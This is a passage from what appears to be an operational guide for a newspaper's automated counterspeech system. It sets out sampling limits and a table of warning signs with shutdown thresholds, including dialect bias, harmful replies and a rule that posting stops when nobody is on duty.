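Weekly samples are too small to show small changes in an error rate reliably. If people check 100 replies and find that five went to harmless posts, the true share could be between about 2 and 11 per cent. The operator should therefore combine several weeks of samples before reacting to a small change, but act immediately when someone is in danger. A named person should be on duty whenever the system is running, with the authority to switch it off without asking the people who built it.

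No study has established when to shut down a counterspeech system. The figures below are suggested starting points for a newspaper that sends a few hundred replies a month. Before the first reply appears, the newspaper should agree on its own figures with the groups it means to defend.

| Warning sign | Measure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmless posts | People check 100 replies a week | Above 5% over a month: raise the detector's threshold. Above 10%: stop posting until a new test is satisfactory. |
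| More false positives in AAE than in SAE | Matched posts and a labelled sample of real comments | If the gap is clear and the AAE rate is at least twice the SAE rate: stop automatic replies and have people who know AAE check flagged posts. |
| One target group gets more refusals or weaker replies | Refusals and human ratings for each group | Have people write the replies for that group until the developer fixes the fault. |
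| A reply contains a slur or a false claim | Reports from readers and reviewers | Delete and correct it publicly. Switch off tailored replies until the cause is known. |
| Reviewers approve bad drafts | Deliberately bad drafts in the queue | If they miss more than two in ten: reduce the workload and recheck recent approvals. |
| More attacks on targets in answered threads | Human labels, compared with threads left unanswered | Stop answering that kind of post. If the rise is general: shut the system down. |
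| An author threatens or identifies a resident | Reports from residents and moderators | End the exchange, hide the comment and contact the resident. Shut the system down if its reply named or tagged that person, or if a second case follows. |
| The target group asks for the replies to stop | A direct contact at a local association | Stop replies about that group the same day. |
| The model, detector or instructions change | A log of versions | Pause until the system has passed the matched tests again. |
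| Nobody is on duty | An hourly confirmation from the supervisor | The software stops posting by itself. |
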